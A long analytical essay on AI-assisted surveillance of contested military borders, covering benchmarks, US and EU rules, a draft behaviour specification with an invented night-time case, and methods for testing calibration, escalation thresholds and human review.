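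*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on recommending military action in 136 scenarios, written from real conflicts since 1945 with the names removed. Claude Opus 4.6's recommendations respected 92.0% of the legal constraints, compared with 88.5% for GPT-5.4 Pro and 31.0% for the small model Llama-3.2-3B. Indiscriminate targeting of civilians accounted for 19% of the violations.

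The gap between large and small models matters in the field because a tower or drone with a poor data link may have to run a small model, or a compressed version of a large one, on its own computer. Compression sharply reduced performance in the benchmark. Asking models to reason step by step reduced violations but took longer. Even the best result had a breach in about one case in twelve, and a commander cannot treat that rate as a measure of safety at a particular border, because the mix of cases there would differ.

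The legal dilemmas in Li and colleagues' scenarios include human shields, cultural sites and military targets beside protected buildings. Another benchmark, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), counts strikes on purely civilian targets separately from strikes on infrastructure with both civilian and military uses, which may be lawful after careful assessment. Both mainly test how a model treats a target whose nature the scenario already describes, but with an ambiguous civilian, that nature is uncertain. Li and colleagues come closest to this problem when they remove 20% to 80% of the tactical information from a scenario, which causes the models' performance to drop steeply. A border system that sends information to such a model should therefore list what the sensors have not established, such as "hands not visible" or "origin of track unknown", instead of leaving gaps for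 the model to fill.

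## A behaviour specification: published rules and a worked draft

A behaviour specification is a written statement of what a system must, may and must not do in given situations. It should include a requirement to list what the sensors have not established. Two well-known sets of published rules deal with similar systems. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons covers military systems that use force, and the European Union's AI Act covers civilian systems that watch borders. Neither applies to an army that uses software only to watch a contested border and alert its soldiers.

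### Rules that begin at the use of force

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It applies to the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, but not to unarmed platforms (Department of Defense, *DoDD 3000.09*, 2023).

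A weapon system counts as autonomous under the directive if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may track potential targets and cue the operator to them. The directive therefore applies to a remotely controlled gun with software that points its gunner to a walker. It probably does not apply if the same software alerts a duty officer who then phones an artillery battery, although the walker is in just as much danger.

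Some of its requirements would suit a surveillance system. Weapons with autonomous functions must pass realistic tests, and their controls must make sense to trained operators and show the system's status. An army could order that its border cameras meet the same requirements.

The directive is due to change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The memorandum also reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). The 90 days ended on 3 September, and no new version seems to have become public by early December. The department has meanwhile set deadlines for its proposed Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term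 deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

The update could extend the directive to surveillance software. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. A border network whose cues routinely led to strikes would then probably fall under the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours a smaller revision that tightens the existing categories, because people routinely confuse them. That revision would be easier to apply, but it would probably leave the duty officer's alerts outside the directive.

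Suppliers may not be able to fill the gap through contract terms. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon wants vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, and that in February and March 2026 it took coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A company that wanted to forbid labelling people "fighter" on a contested border could face similar resistance.

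### Rules that stop at military use

The AI Act lists "high-risk" uses of AI, which carry extra duties for the companies that supply the systems and the authorities that run them. One listed use is detecting, recognising or identifying people for migration or border control. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of surveillance towers and drones that flag people for a patrol. The Commission reasons that an alert can immediately lead to a search or detention, with little time or opportunity to contest it.

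Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains that human review of a system's output does not take the system out of the EU AI Act's high-risk class. The US Department of Homeland Security took nearly the opposite view of its own surveillance software. The Act also applies to companies based outside the EU that sell systems there, including American and Israeli tower makers, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

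Article 14 of the Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard it and stop the system. Other articles require automatic logs and information about accuracy. These duties are sensible, but the simulated drone mission showed that awareness of automation bias is a weak defence against it. Article 14 also lets the supplier decide what a cue says. A tower that labelled every ambiguous person on foot a "potential threat" could comply if its staff had training and an off switch.

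None of this applies to border systems yet. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for border systems. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. A system already in service on 2 December 2027 has to comply only if its design changes significantly, but public authorities must bring all their high-risk systems into line by 2 August 2030. A border force that switches on a tower in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years without meeting these duties.

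Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because of the word "exclusively", the Act still covers police use of a tower that an army and a border police force share. If the army takes over the tower solely for defence, the Act's duties end, even though the cameras, the software and the people walking past are the same.

| Use of the system | US directive | EU AI Act |
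|---|---|---|
| Soldiers use it inside a weapon, to cue targets to a gunner | Applies | Excluded |
| Soldiers use it only to watch and alert | Does not apply | Excluded |
| Border police use it to send patrols | Does not apply | High-risk |
| Rescue services alone use it to find people in distress | Does not apply | Outside the border category |

Contested borders are where an army is most likely to run the equipment and where a wrong cue is most likely to lead to shooting. The law of armed conflict still binds the commander who plans an attack, but it does not specify how the software should behave.

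### A draft: what the system may conclude

The nine clauses below are a proposal for that second row of the table. No army or border force has adopted them.

*Clause 1. The system must report observations separately from inferences, and must list the observations behind each inference.*

If the system reports its observations separately from its conclusions, an operator can check the observations against the picture, which isn't possible with a bare conclusion. The separation also helps any later inquiry, such as the one after Uludere, establish what the sensors showed. Developers who train later software on the records could use the observations without copying the conclusions.

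*Clause 2. The system may answer "unknown" to any question about what a person is doing or who they are, and must do so when the evidence does not support a label.*

Software that cannot answer "unknown" will pick the most probable label, so it may label a group of people "cattle". "Unknown" also has a legal meaning for soldiers, because the rule of doubt requires them to treat an unknown person as a civilian. A supplier could set the software to answer "unknown" almost every time to avoid being wrong. Operators should therefore get a monthly figure for the share of tracks labelled unknown, and a record of what those tracks turned out to be. Testing has to determine how much evidence a label needs.

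*Clause 3. The system must not infer that a person is a fighter from location, hour, load or a visible rifle, whether it finds one of these signs or all of them.*

The last part is needed because the signs tend to occur together. Suppose that night travel, a heavy load and a route away from the road are each five times as common among fighters as among everyone else. Software that treats them as independent evidence multiplies the three factors and raises a base rate of 0.2% to 20%. But porters show all three signs for the same reason, to avoid customs. Once the camera has detected the load, the other signs add almost no evidence, and the right figure is about 1%.

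The clause restricts how the system labels a person, but not how urgently it alerts the operator. The system can rank a man with a rifle near an outpost as the most urgent cue of the night, as long as the cue describes him as a man with a rifle. It may treat an act such as shooting at a post as evidence of fighting, and may add a report from a source outside its own sensors. It should still put the act first, because the operator can replay it.

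*Clause 4. For every sign of threat that the system checks, it must also check a sign of civilian life, and must report what it looked for and did not find.*

A detector built only to find weapons reports a weapon or nothing, and few operators read "nothing" as evidence that someone is harmless. Signs of civilian life include children, grazing animals, a trip out from a village earlier that evening, regular use of the path and a raised white cloth. Half of the people killed at Uludere were children, and a thermal image might have shown their height. "Looked for children, none seen" and "image too poor to judge height" should be different messages, since only the first is evidence that no children are present.

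To learn which paths civilians use, the system has to record them. An army could use those records to single out individuals, and villagers have good reason to fear that. The system can avoid most of the danger by storing counts for each path, such as "mule groups on 11 of the last 30 nights", instead of a history for each person.

### Who receives a cue, and what comes with it

*Clause 5. The system must keep a security route and a rescue route, each with a time limit and a second recipient.*

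If nobody acknowledges a security cue within two minutes, or a rescue cue within ten, the system sends it to somebody else. A second recipient might have caught the two alarms that South Korean soldiers missed in 2021. If an operator misses one alert in five, and a second recipient misses one in five of those passed on, only one in 25 goes unanswered. That holds only if they miss alerts for different reasons, so a second recipient at the next desk who has dealt with the same 300 false alarms adds little.

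The second recipient, who handles rescue, should work outside the security chain, for example at a clinic or rescue centre. At Cutro, the authorities treated a boat as a police matter until it broke up. The same track may need both the security and rescue routes, because a fighter can be bleeding to death and a smuggler can have hypothermia. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, only a system used exclusively for rescue falls outside the border category, so a civilian force that ran both routes would have to meet the high-risk duties for the network.

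*Clause 6. Each cue must show the system's confidence, the main alternatives and the missing evidence.*

The system should state its confidence in claims that can be checked, such as whether an object is a rifle, and should base that confidence on its past results in the same sector and weather. An operator who reads "rifle 30%, stick or tool 60%" will look at the person's hands, while "possible weapon" gives the operator a conclusion before they have looked. The display should list missing evidence on its own line because operators can take a blank space as reassuring.

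Unless the cue is urgent, the operator should see the image and the observations first, record an interpretation, and only then see the system's inferences. If the operator's interpretation and the inferences disagree, the system should get a second image.

*Clause 7. When a track passes to another unit, the label "unknown" must go with it, along with the history and the original source. Nobody may change the label without entering new evidence.*

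Uncertainty about a sighting tends to get lost as reports are passed on. An operator reports "possibly armed", the next post writes "armed group", and headquarters receives two reports that agree. If each message names the camera it came from, headquarters can see that both reports have the same source. Under this clause, the American officers would have included their doubts about the caravan at Uludere in their alert.

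*Clause 8. The system must report when fog, damage, jamming, a lost link or a clock error reduces what it can detect, on each affected cue and on the map.*

A quiet screen can mean that the valley is empty or that the camera cannot see. When visibility is poor, the system should stop using confidence figures that its makers measured in clear weather, and answer "unknown" more often. It should also check its clocks for faults as well as its cameras, as the 2022 crossing in South Korea showed.

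*Clause 9. The system must keep the images, the track, every cue and label, and the operator's response, and must keep a copy outside the unit that used them.*

The AI Act requires authorities to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. That would be too short for the most serious cases, since the Uludere families were still pursuing a complaint ten years after the strike. The system can delete ordinary tracks within weeks, which protects the people on them, and keep any track that ended in force, detention, injury or death until a court or inquiry has finished with it. It should also keep a random sample of the tracks that raised no alert, because reviewers can't find the cases it missed if it keeps only alerts.

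### Six people and two mules at 02:10

An invented case shows how the clauses fit together. A ceasefire line runs along a ridge, and the army has a general warning of a raid. At 02:10 a radar picks up movement below the ridge, and a thermal camera finds six people and two animals on a path that leads to a village 3.6 kilometres away. One person is carrying a long object. At their current pace, they will reach the village at about 03:10. An outpost stands 1.5 kilometres to the side of the path.

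| Time | Recipient | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | Operator, security route | Six people, two large animals, walking towards village at 3.6 km/h. One long object. Track begins at ridge, origin unknown. Status unknown. |
| 02:12 | Operator, after entering a reading | Object: stick or tool 60%, rifle 30%, other 10%. Animals: mules 90%. Not visible: hands of four people, contents of loads. Light mist. |
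| 02:18 | Operator, silent update | Second camera: object touches ground at each step. Two people about 1.3 m tall. Sacks on both mules. Mule groups on this path 11 of last 30 nights. Status unknown, priority lowered. |
| 02:31 | Rescue desk | One person stopped at 02:21 and has not moved for 10 minutes. Group now 600 m ahead. 2 °C. |
| 02:34 | Neighbouring post | Track entering your sector: five people, two mules. Status unknown since 02:10. All evidence from cameras 2 and 3. |
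| 02:41 | Rescue centre, second recipient | Rescue cue unanswered for 10 minutes. Person still not moving. |
| 02:46 | Operator and neighbouring post | Fog: cameras 2 and 3 blind since 02:45. Position from radar only. Number of people no longer confirmed. |

At 02:10 the operator's screen shows a ten-second clip and a map with the track and the observations. She types her interpretation into a box, "smugglers, or herders", and only then sees the system's estimates, which are consistent with hers. If she had typed "armed men", the disagreement would have triggered a drone launch. At 02:20 she phones the village's contact, who says that two families are expecting relatives back with flour. She enters the call as evidence from outside the sensors. The label stays "unknown" because the contact could be mistaken about which group this is, but nobody needs to wake the commander.

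The system issues one cue and one silent update for the whole party, instead of a separate alarm for each walker. The person who stopped needs a separate cue, because the decision is now whether someone is freezing rather than whether the group is dangerous. No one at the rescue desk answers, and at 02:41 the system alerts people who can send a medic.

The system should raise or lower the alert based on what it learns, using simple arithmetic. Suppose that one in 50 groups on this path at night consists of fighters.

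| What the system learns | Times as common among fighters | Chance that the group are fighters |
|---|---|---|
| A group is on the path at night | (starting point) | 2% |
| One person carries a long object | 3 | 6% |
| Then: two people are the height of children | one-tenth | 0.6% |
| Or instead: they leave the mules and spread out facing the outpost | 50 | 75% |

The hour, the sacks and the distance from the road do not appear in the table because every group on this path shares them. A second group approaching from the other side or an object set up on a tripod would also raise the alert level. Evidence that the group had left the village that evening would lower it.

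Even the 75% needs a caution, because people also scatter and lie down when they hear a drone. If the operator had sent one overhead a minute earlier, spreading out might be only five times as common among fighters as among civilians, and the chance would fall to 23%. The cue should therefore read "four people spreading out 400 m from outpost, drone overhead since 02:17". Soldiers at the outpost can take cover as soon as they get that message, but whether they may shoot depends on what the people do next.

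### Too many alerts

A system that can label tracks "unknown" will give operators more to review. In the earlier example of 10,000 tracks, the classifier raised about 219 "fighter" alerts. If the draft rules labelled 1,000 tracks "unknown" and an operator spent two minutes on each, the review would take 33 hours, compared with about seven hours for the 219 alerts. That workload could lead operators to dismiss alerts, as guards on South Korea's fence have done.

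The system should therefore be able to label a track "unknown" without automatically cueing the operator. It should first use its own equipment, and then call a human only if the answer would change what somebody does. Suppose a second camera settles 700 of the 1,000 tracks, and 200 of the other 300 are walking away from anything the army guards and show no sign of distress. The operator then gets 100 cues, which take three hours and 20 minutes to check. The drawback is that if one of the 200 is a fighter, no human will look at him that night.

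Some nights will still bring more cues than people can handle. A supplier would be tempted to have the software raise its threshold until the number is manageable, and the operator would not know. The draft would need a further rule requiring the system to report the overflow to the next unit up and log the cues that nobody opened. A commander can then decide whether to send more staff or accept the risk.

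### Fighters who pose as civilians

Fighters who learn that mules and children lower the system's alert level can bring mules, and some may bring children. The law of armed conflict forbids killing or wounding an enemy by pretending to be a civilian, but not all fighters obey it.

Disguise weakens the evidence for harmlessness without creating evidence of a threat. If every group of fighters on the path started to travel with mules and sacks, the system could learn nothing from those signs, and the chance that a given group were fighters would go back to 2%. A commander who then treated all mule parties as fighters would be wrong 49 times out of 50. The commander can reasonably give more weight instead to signs that are hard to fake. Fighters can easily hire a mule for a night, but it is much harder for them to have left the village that evening and have somebody there who can name them.

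The system should also keep following tracks after it lowers their priority, and choose some at random for a full check. If it checks one low-priority track in 20, a disguised party that makes ten crossings has a 40% chance of being fully checked at least once. An army could publish a specification like this one and keep the weights and the random choices secret.

A lone attacker dressed as a herder may still get within range of an outpost, and a system that reports only observations will have described a herder. Soldiers can reduce the danger by keeping people at a distance, for example by ordering them over a loudspeaker to stop and show their hands. Some posts don't have enough space for this, and under the draft, soldiers there bear a risk that a looser rule would shift to the herders.

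### Delay during a raid

An operator should not have to type a first reading during an attack. Twenty people running at three metres a second cover 800 metres in under four and a half minutes, whereas the careful sequence in the invented case took eight minutes from first cue to second camera.

If a track could reach soldiers or residents before the next check would finish, the system should therefore send its observations to everyone at once and skip the steps that wait for an answer. "Twenty people running towards outpost, 800 m, about four minutes" takes no longer to send than "attack", and soldiers can take cover, call for help and aim without a label. The twenty may also be villagers running from shelling. The commanders responsible for Gaza's yellow line argue that waiting for proof invites another surprise attack, and they are right about warning time. This supports sending the first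 message immediately, but it doesn't require identifying the people in that message.

An attacker may begin by destroying the cameras. Under clause 8 the system reports each failure, but an operator could mistake these reports for unrelated faults, especially on a line where equipment breaks down every day. The system should therefore raise a separate security cue when several sensors along one stretch fail within minutes of each other.

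The draft causes the most delay at close range. When a lone figure comes out of the fog 60 metres from a sentry, there may be no useful image to show and no time to consult an operator, and "status unknown" will not help the sentry much. He has to judge by what he can see, under the same self-defence rules that would apply if the post had no cameras.

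## Testing whether the system escalates at the right moments

The draft specification requires the system to state its confidence, to answer "unknown" when the evidence is weak, and to call a human when the answer would change what somebody does. A supplier could satisfy that wording with meaningless confidence figures, or by sending operators so many tracks that they stop looking. An army can detect these failures only by measuring how the system performs.

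### Whether 90% confidence means 90%

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so labels given 90% confidence should be right 90% of the time. To check this, testers collect the tracks the system labelled with about 90% confidence and count the correct labels. If 400 of 500 labels are right, the system is right 80% of the time and is overconfident by 10 points. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 3 points in 500 tracks. If only 20 tracks had 90% confidence and 16 labels were right, the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%, so the testers couldn't conclude that the system was overconfident.

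Testers often compress the check into one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the labels into bins by confidence, measure the gap in each bin, and average the gaps, with more weight for fuller bins:

ECE = sum over all bins of (labels in bin / all labels) × |accuracy in bin − confidence in bin|

*GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) reports a low ECE, 2.0%, for a model that chooses from a fixed set of answers to questions. But because ECE is an average, a low value can hide a large gap between confidence and accuracy for a small group. If a border system labels 9,500 deer and cattle with 99% confidence and is right 99% of the time, and the only people it sees are the 500 tracks above, its ECE is 0.5%. It is still 10 points overconfident about the people.

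The result also depends on how testers group the tracks. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration for a chosen grouping, so that within each group the stated probability must equal the share of cases in which the label is true. If 300 of the 500 people crossed by day and 200 at night, and the system labelled 285 of the daytime group and 115 of the night-time group correctly, it was right 95% of the time by day and 57.5% at night. A supplier who lowered every 90% to 80% would correct the overall figure, but the daytime figure would become less accurate and the night-time figure would still be more than 20 points too high. If testers put all tracks in a single group, a system can pass without distinguishing fighters from civilians. In the earlier sector, where 0.2% of tracks were fighters, software could do this by giving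 every track a 0.2% chance of being a fighter.

Better calibration does not always help operators. Nalisnick and colleagues cite one experiment in which people made better decisions when the machine's confidence was skewed, and another in which confidence scores helped whether or not they were calibrated. One explanation is that people know things the machine does not, so a score that is right on average can be wrong in the cases where the operator already has a good idea of the answer. An army should therefore test separately whether operators use the scores well. The software still needs calibrated probabilities to decide which tracks to pass on.

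### The tracks the system decides alone

Two measures describe how much the system keeps to itself and how well it does there:

coverage = tracks decided alone / all tracks

selective risk = errors on tracks decided alone / tracks decided alone

Test results must report selective risk, the error rate on the cases the system decides itself, together with coverage, the share of cases it decides. A system that correctly identifies one obvious cow and escalates everything else has a selective risk of zero.

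A system that demands more confidence before it decides alone will have lower coverage and should have lower selective risk. Doku (2026) proves in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* that this holds only if no band of cases is more accurate than the cases with higher confidence. In Doku's tests on film ratings, online shopping and hospital triage, the condition mostly held when the system was unsure because it had little data, but it could fail when circumstances had changed since the system collected its data. With film ratings split by date, confidence based on the number of past ratings broke the condition as often as abstaining at random did.

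The draft specification has a similar weak point. Its count of past observations, "Mule groups on 11 of last 30 nights", is good evidence while the path stays in use. If the army closes a pass or moves the line, the count is still as high, but it is weak evidence of who is on the path tonight.

### When a track is worth an operator's time

The system needs a rule for when to escalate. Let *p* be the probability that a track is a real case, such as an infiltrator or an injured person. Let *R* be the loss from a review, *M* the loss from a miss, and *h* the share of real cases that the operator catches.

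If the system keeps the track to itself, the expected cost is *pM*. If it escalates, it pays *R* for certain, and the operator still misses a share 1 − *h* of real cases, so the expected cost is *R* + *p*(1 − *h*)*M*. Escalation is cheaper when *R* + *p*(1 − *h*)*M* < *pM*, which simplifies to *R* < *phM*, or

*p* > *R* / (*hM*).

If a review takes two minutes, an operator catches 80% of real cases, and the army counts a miss as equal to 2,000 minutes of work, the escalation threshold is 2 / (0.8 × 2,000), or 0.125%. The system should then escalate some tracks that are almost certainly harmless. If tired operators catch only 40% of real cases, the threshold doubles to 0.25%, because each review is half as likely to catch one.

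Thresholds this low make calibration hard to test where it matters most. If the system states 0.1% for tracks whose real chance is 0.3%, it will silently fail to escalate people it should have passed on. Among 1,000 such tracks, testers would expect three real cases instead of one, a difference that chance can easily produce. *Calibrating Conditional Risk* (Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to work on the probabilities anyway. In its experiments on a standard set of small images, multiplying costs by estimated probabilities gave a more accurate estimate of a classifier's expected loss than training a model to predict the loss directly.

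The formula leaves out the harm an operator can do by confirming a threat that isn't there. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, charge a human reviewer for errors in both directions. If the operator wrongly confirms a share *f* of harmless tracks, and each of those errors costs *F*, the system should escalate when

*p* > (*R* + *fF*) / (*hM* + *fF*).

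On a contested border, the harm *F* can be a death. If *F* equals *M* in the example above, and the operator wrongly confirms one in every 100 harmless people, the threshold rises from 0.125% to about 1.4%. An army that wants operators to see more tracks can lower the threshold by reducing *F*, for which it must make sure that a confirmed cue leads to a loudspeaker or a second camera before a rifle.

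Testers can also change which score the escalation threshold applies to. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) compares three triggers for deferring to a single reviewer when some errors are worse than others: the model's raw confidence, confidence recalibrated for each class, and an estimate of the risk of error built from several signals. A border test could run all three on the same recordings.

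### Who sets the cost of a missed life

Every threshold implies a value for *M*, even when the loss is a life and no price list supplies one. The implied value is *M* = *R* / (*hp*). If a supplier ships software with a threshold of 1%, and operators take two minutes and catch 80%, the supplier has valued a missed person at 250 minutes of an operator's time, a little over four hours. Nobody would approve that figure if they saw it, but it isn't visible without the calculation.

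Whoever answers for the deaths, such as a defence minister or the general in charge of the border, should set *M* after hearing from medics, lawyers and people who live there. Suppliers and shift commanders with a backlog have an interest in fewer alerts. The people who set *M* seldom suffer the consequences themselves, since soldiers are harmed by a missed attacker, and porters and refugees by a missed injury.

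Some people will object that *M* puts a number on a life, much as the ICRC objects to reducing judgments about people to numbers in a target profile. The objection is strong against a number that decides who gets shot, and the rule of doubt applies however much work a review takes. But *M* decides only whom a human looks at. If the army doesn't choose a value, the supplier's default stays in place, and an infinite value would send all 10,000 tracks to operators who could not review them properly. A more practical method starts from the operators' capacity. The army works out how many cues they can review well in a night, lowers the threshold until the system sends that many, calculates the implied value of *M*, and publishes it or at least signs off on it.

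Rescue needs its own threshold because every term in the formula changes. A woman sitting on a hillside may have a 0.01% chance of being a fighter and a 2% chance of dying by morning. The share *h* now depends on whether a medic can reach her in time. *F* is small because a needless visit from a medic takes an hour, whereas one from a patrol can end in a shooting.

In the earlier desert example, 200 walkers a week stopped for hours, and four of them were dying. If checking each one takes a 30-minute drone flight and saves half of the dying, each life saved takes 50 staff hours. That is a small amount of staff time by any standard a government would defend in public, but the flights still total 100 hours a week. The number of drone crews therefore limits how many people can be rescued.

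### One thousand tracks, two sets of errors

A test of the software alone leaves out the people who handle its hardest cases. In a joint test, the operators who will use the system work through the tracks it escalates, and testers count both the software's errors and the operators'.

| Who decides | Tracks | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| Operators | 200 | 20 | 10% |
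| Both together | 1,000 | 36 | 3.6% |

The system decides 80% of tracks itself (its coverage) and gets 2% of those wrong (its selective risk). Operators get 10% of the remaining tracks wrong, so the joint error is 3.6%. A supplier could truthfully advertise the 2%, but that figure leaves out the operators' errors. The operators' higher error rate doesn't mean they are worse than the software, because the software passed them the tracks that were hardest for it.

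To judge the escalations, testers should record the software's best guess on each of those 200 tracks before the operators see anything, so that they can compare its errors with the operators' errors. If the software would have been wrong on 60, the system would have made 76 errors without operators, and the 200 reviews removed 40 of them, or one for every five reviews. Reviewing is worthwhile if avoiding one error justifies five reviews, which is the kind of break-even point that Singh and colleagues calculate. If the operators had made 70 errors on the same tracks, escalating them would have made the results worse.

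Some published measures count only the machine's errors. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) defines risk reduction as the fall in errors among automatically accepted cases. By that formula, the escalation above cut errors from 76 to 16, a reduction of 79%. When the operators' errors are included, the total fell from 76 to 36, a reduction of 53%.

Testing a system together with its human reviewers can reveal differences that testing it alone misses. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits, in which a system reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Two of the systems had nearly equal accuracy working alone, 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76% with human help, one needed clinicians to review 39.2% of its cases and the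 other 29.6%. At those rates, a border system following 1,000 tracks would send operators 392 or 296 cues to review. The second system needed less review because it was better at spotting its own likely mistakes.

### What learning to defer assumes about the reviewer

Software can also learn when to hand a case to a human, a technique called learning to defer. Developers train one component to label cases and another to choose between that label and a human's judgement. In the standard version described by Nalisnick and colleagues, the system defers when the human is more likely than the system to be right about a case. That rule treats all errors as equally bad, so a border system would have to weight errors by how bad they are, as in the threshold formula.

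The system also needs an estimate of how accurate its human operator is, and most research has assumed that this accuracy never changes. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The paper's method uses the reviewer's recent results to decide which cases to defer, so the system handles more cases itself when the reviewer's accuracy drops. This beat the standard method on everyday images, chest X-rays and hate speech, though with simulated reviewers. It may be the wrong approach on a border, because the software still can't interpret an ambiguous track when the operator is tired, and bringing in a rested operator would help more.

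The availability of reviewers is a separate assumption. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) does not cover reviewers whose behaviour changes or who are sometimes unavailable, which it lists as a limitation. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) allows for both, and includes a test in which a reviewer's accuracy drifts between perfect and random.

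Training also takes a lot of reviewers' time, because the standard method needs every reviewer's answer to every training case. Ten operators reviewing 5,000 recorded tracks at two minutes each would need almost 1,700 hours in total. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, matched the standard method's accuracy with fewer than 40% of the queries by choosing which expert to ask about each case. Their method still needs training cases with known answers, but at a border nobody ever learns who most of the people were.

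The hardest assumption to meet is that the reviewer relies only on information the system can observe. Nalisnick and colleagues show that the component that decides when to defer must be able to identify the cases in which the human does better, and that it cannot do so when the human relies on information the system cannot observe. Local knowledge is information of that kind. The gendarmes near Uludere knew which villagers traded over which path, but software could not have learned from the drone footage that it should ask them that night. An army can work around this gap by routinely sending the local post a short description of doubtful tracks and letting the people there say when they recognise something.

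### When cues arrive faster than anyone can review them

The joint test assumed that operators reached every cue in time. At two minutes per cue, one operator can review 30 an hour. If 40 arrive each hour, the backlog grows by ten an hour, and after three hours a new cue waits an hour before anyone opens it. At 3.6 kilometres an hour, the group in the invented case would have reached the village by then.

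If operators reach only 150 of the 200 cues, and the software's own guess stands for the other 50, there are 16 errors from the software alone, 15 from the operators and 15 from the unopened cues. The joint error rises from 3.6% to 4.6%. If the operators instead rush through all 200 and their error rate doubles to 20%, the total is 56 errors, or 5.6%. With these invented numbers, reviewing fewer cues properly leads to fewer errors. Testers should run the joint test at several arrival rates, including the rate on the busiest night on record.

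In *To Defer or Not to Defer*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) work out the best policy for a system that shares a limited pool of experts. Each new case in the queue delays later ones, so the policy counts the expected delay as well as the review itself. In the terms used here, *R* grows with the backlog. As the queue lengthens, the system escalates only cases that meet a higher threshold, and when the queue is full it cannot escalate at all. In their simulations on question-answering tasks, accounting for the queue made a large difference when the experts fell behind and none when they kept up.

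Two of the model's assumptions do not fit a border. The first is that experts are always right, but a soldier probably makes the most mistakes at the end of a long queue. The second is that delay does equal harm in every case, but a man walking away from the line can wait an hour and someone lying still at 2 °C can't. Operators should therefore see cues in order of how much harm a delay would do, and rescue cues should never wait behind security cues.

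A threshold that rises with the backlog is also highest on the busiest nights, which is why the draft specification needs its rule on reporting overflow. Demand can outgrow staffing for years as well as hours. GAO found that apprehensions on the Canadian border, where CBP is short of people to watch the feeds, more than tripled between fiscal years 2019 and 2024.

### Staging the ambiguous cases

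Testers should stage hard cases with volunteers on a closed range, because recordings of ordinary nights contain few such cases and nobody knows who the people in them were. The volunteers should play at least families with children, herders with rifles, smugglers with loaded mules, and injured people. Others should play infiltrators, because otherwise a system that never raised an alert would pass.

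Each group should walk the same routes at the same hours, on every kind of terrain along the border and in every season, including winter, which South Korea's trials left out. Testers should not put children on a freezing mountain, so short adults will have to stand in for them in some conditions. They should note this when they report the results.

Before each test walk begins, the testers write down who each person is, what they carry, what they will do and what the right response would be: alert the security route, alert the rescue route, keep watching, or do nothing. Recording the answers first avoids the argument that followed Uludere, when members of parliament watched the footage already knowing who had died. "Unknown" must count as a right answer wherever the camera shows too little to judge, because marking it wrong encourages suppliers to build systems that guess.

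Some test cases should pair a herder with a mock fighter who carries the same rifle down the same path at the same pace. Because the two look and behave alike, the system should give the same output for both. If it doesn't, it is using a cue the testers did not intend, perhaps the volunteers' boots, and they need to find out what it is.

The developer must not see the test cases. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled military systems, requires an independent test set that shares nothing with the developer's data and includes kinds of cases that are new to the software. Chatrath and colleagues choose the escalation rule on one set of cases, freeze it, and then examine it on another, because a threshold chosen for its good results on one set will look better on that set than on others.

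Testers should report results for each group. If the system makes 12 errors in 400 staged cases, its overall error rate is 3%. But if all 12 errors involve injured people lying down, and the test included 100 such people, the system missed 12% of them. Singh and colleagues found the same pattern on 15 datasets, from credit fraud to medical screening, in which one class was rare. They used conformal prediction, which gives each case a set of possible labels designed to contain the true label in, say, 90% of cases. The system decides alone when the set holds one label and calls a human when it holds several or none.

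When the guarantee applied only to all cases together, the method could meet it even if the set contained the true label for fewer than 1% of rare cases. Setting a separate threshold for each class raised that share for rare classes by an average of 61.7 percentage points. A border system would likewise need a separate threshold for injured people, and enough examples of injured people to set it.

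### How many cases are enough

A system can pass a test without errors and still have a nonzero error rate. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases would be 0.99 to the power *n*, which falls below 5% at 299 cases. About 300 error-free cases are therefore enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. More generally, the 95% upper limit on the error rate after *n* error-free cases is roughly 3/*n*.

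| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
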